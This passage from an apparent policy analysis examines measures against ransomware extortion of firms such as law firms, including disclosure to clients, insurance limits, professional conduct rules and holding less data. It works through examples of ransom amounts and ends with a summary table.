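Reporting payments to the government would improve the statistics but have little effect on whether a firm pays. The Home Office concluded that even a duty to report a payment beforehand would change little of substance by itself. In an October 2025 Commons debate, carried by Westminster Brief, a speaker called for a report within 72 hours of any payment, with a civil penalty for failing to file. Investigators would then know where to look while they might still trace the money. The British plan, by contrast, may let a victim wait until the 28-day report.

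Requiring the firm to tell its clients about a breach would affect its decision more. Suppose it would lose $4 million of business if clients learned of the breach and another $6 million if its files were published, and that paying cuts the chance of each by 60 percentage points. The gang could then charge up to $6 million. If the firm has to tell its clients anyway, paying only makes publication less likely, so the gang could charge at most $3.6 million.

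Public disclosure tells other gangs who pays and how much. The government could instead publish totals by industry and require the firm to give the details only to affected clients. A firm might still hide the payment behind an intermediary, as MonsterCloud's alleged methods show.

Clients can protect themselves only if they hear about the theft soon, but a firm may delay telling them for fear that the notice will help them sue. A law could provide that prompt notice isn't an admission of fault, or reduce penalties for firms that give it. The protection shouldn't cover the original security failure, or clients would bear the losses from the firm's carelessness. Jones Day told its affected clients and reportedly refused to pay, which suggests that a firm can do both, but a single example can't establish that the notice caused the refusal.

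### Insurers and professional rules

Insurance can raise the ransom a firm will pay, by an amount that depends on the terms of the cover. Suppose the attackers' silence is worth $5 million to a firm. Without insurance, the firm would pay up to $5 million. It would agree to a ransom of up to $10 million if its insurer covered half of any ransom, and up to $15 million if its insurer covered the first $10 million. Regulators could therefore require policyholders to bear a large share of any payment for silence, while leaving insurers free to cover recovery, legal advice and notices to clients. Keeping this other cover matters because many firms get their response experts through their insurer.

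France uses insurance to encourage reporting instead. Since 2023, insurers there can compensate a business for cyberattack losses only if the business files a complaint within 72 hours of learning of the attack. This gives the police information without limiting how much insurers may pay.

Professional conduct rules would reach the law firms that a partial ban leaves out. A legal regulator could require a firm to tell affected clients before it pays, and to record what it expects the payment to achieve. Partners have more to fear from losing their licences than from a fine on their firm. The disclosure requirement would also reduce the conflict of interest, because partners could no longer quietly pay to protect themselves. The main weakness of these rules is that they would cover only lawyers, so fund managers and therapists would need their own.

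The American Bar Association advised in 2018 that lawyers must tell current clients about a breach that affects their confidential information, but it didn't find the same ethical duty to former clients. A gang that steals twenty years of a law firm's files could therefore hold the secrets of many former clients whom the advice doesn't require the firm to tell, although data protection laws may require it to notify some of them.

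### Holding less data

Deleting old files reduces what a victim can lose in a theft, while the other measures try to change what the victim does afterwards. Deletion works even if gangs never notice it. If the 50 high-stakes victims in the example had half as much to lose and their ransoms fell from $2 million to $1 million, gangs would collect $20 million less, which is more than twice what they would lose from a ban on payments by the other 950 victims.

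The Home Office notes that many organisations have instead been collecting more data about their customers, including how people behave and where they go. AI makes this riskier, because a gang no longer needs to pay people to search through old files for something valuable.

A law firm can't delete all its sensitive files. It has to keep some for years in case a client sues or a regulator asks for them, and it still needs the papers for next month's merger. It could keep closed cases offline, where an intruder in its network can't copy them, and return original documents to clients when a case ends. Halving the number of files wouldn't necessarily halve the ransom, since one current secret may be worth more to an extortionist than a thousand old ones.

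| Measure | What changes for a high-stakes victim | Main way around it or limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on paying for silence | Can't legally buy a promise of deletion | The gang locks something and sells a key |
| Disclosure of payments to clients | Can't hide the breach from them by paying | Payment through an intermediary |
| Protection for prompt notice | Has less to fear from telling clients | A late or vague notice |
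| Limits on insurance | Spends more of its own money | Wealthy firms pay anyway |
| Professional conduct rules | Partners risk their licences | Each rule covers one profession |
| Holding less data | Has less to lose | Current secrets and files it must keep |
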